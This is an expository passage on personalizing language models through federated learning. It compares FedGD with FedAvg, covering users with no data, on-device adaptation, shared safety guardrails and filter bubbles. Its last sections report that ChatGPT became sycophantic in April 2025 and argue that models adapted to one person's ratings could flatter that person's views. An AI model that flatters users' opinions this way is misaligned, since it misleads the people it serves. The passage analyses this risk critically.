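Personalization depends on data from every user, including those who supply the least, and a balanced starting model can increase this dependence. With unequal groups, FedGD's shared model was right only 55% of the time before adaptation, so a user who supplied no comparisons would get a model little better than guessing. Plain FedAvg would have given such users in the elementary-humorous group a model that agreed with them 98% of the time. A developer could provide a separate default model for people without data, but would then have to decide whose preferences it should follow.

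FedGD helps users who connect only occasionally, because the final adaptation happens entirely on the device. A phone needs to download the shared model only once and faces no deadline. But it must still be able to train the model, and many phones that can't join the federated rounds couldn't adapt their own copy either. A device that never connects can't download the shared model, so its user gets no tailored starting point.

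### What personal models leave unsettled

Developers set some behaviour for everyone, including what a model refuses to do. If harmlessness were a personal preference, a user who wanted dangerous instructions could train the model to provide them. Koo and colleagues accept that a deployed system would need "robust safety guardrails" alongside personalization. Such limits protect third parties, who have no say in someone else's personal model. But people disagree about when a model should refuse, for example when asked frank questions about drugs or sex. As long as one rule applies to everybody, personal models can't resolve that disagreement, and the developer still has to combine conflicting views by averaging, voting or some other method.

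A more general objection is that personal models may only confirm what their users already think. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalization could create "filter bubbles" and reinforce harmful biases, but they respond that their method explicitly models harmlessness. This response is weak because a model can flatter someone's political opinions without writing anything that a harmlessness test would catch. ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025 after training on ratings from many users, and a model that adapts to one person's ratings has even less to prevent sycophancy.

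Personalizing only some features of an answer would be safer. Reading level and humour, the features in Kim and colleagues' simulation, carry little risk. But a comparison doesn't record whether someone chose an answer for its style or because it matched their views. The objection also applies to a single shared model, which can confirm the majority's views and repeat them to everyone else.
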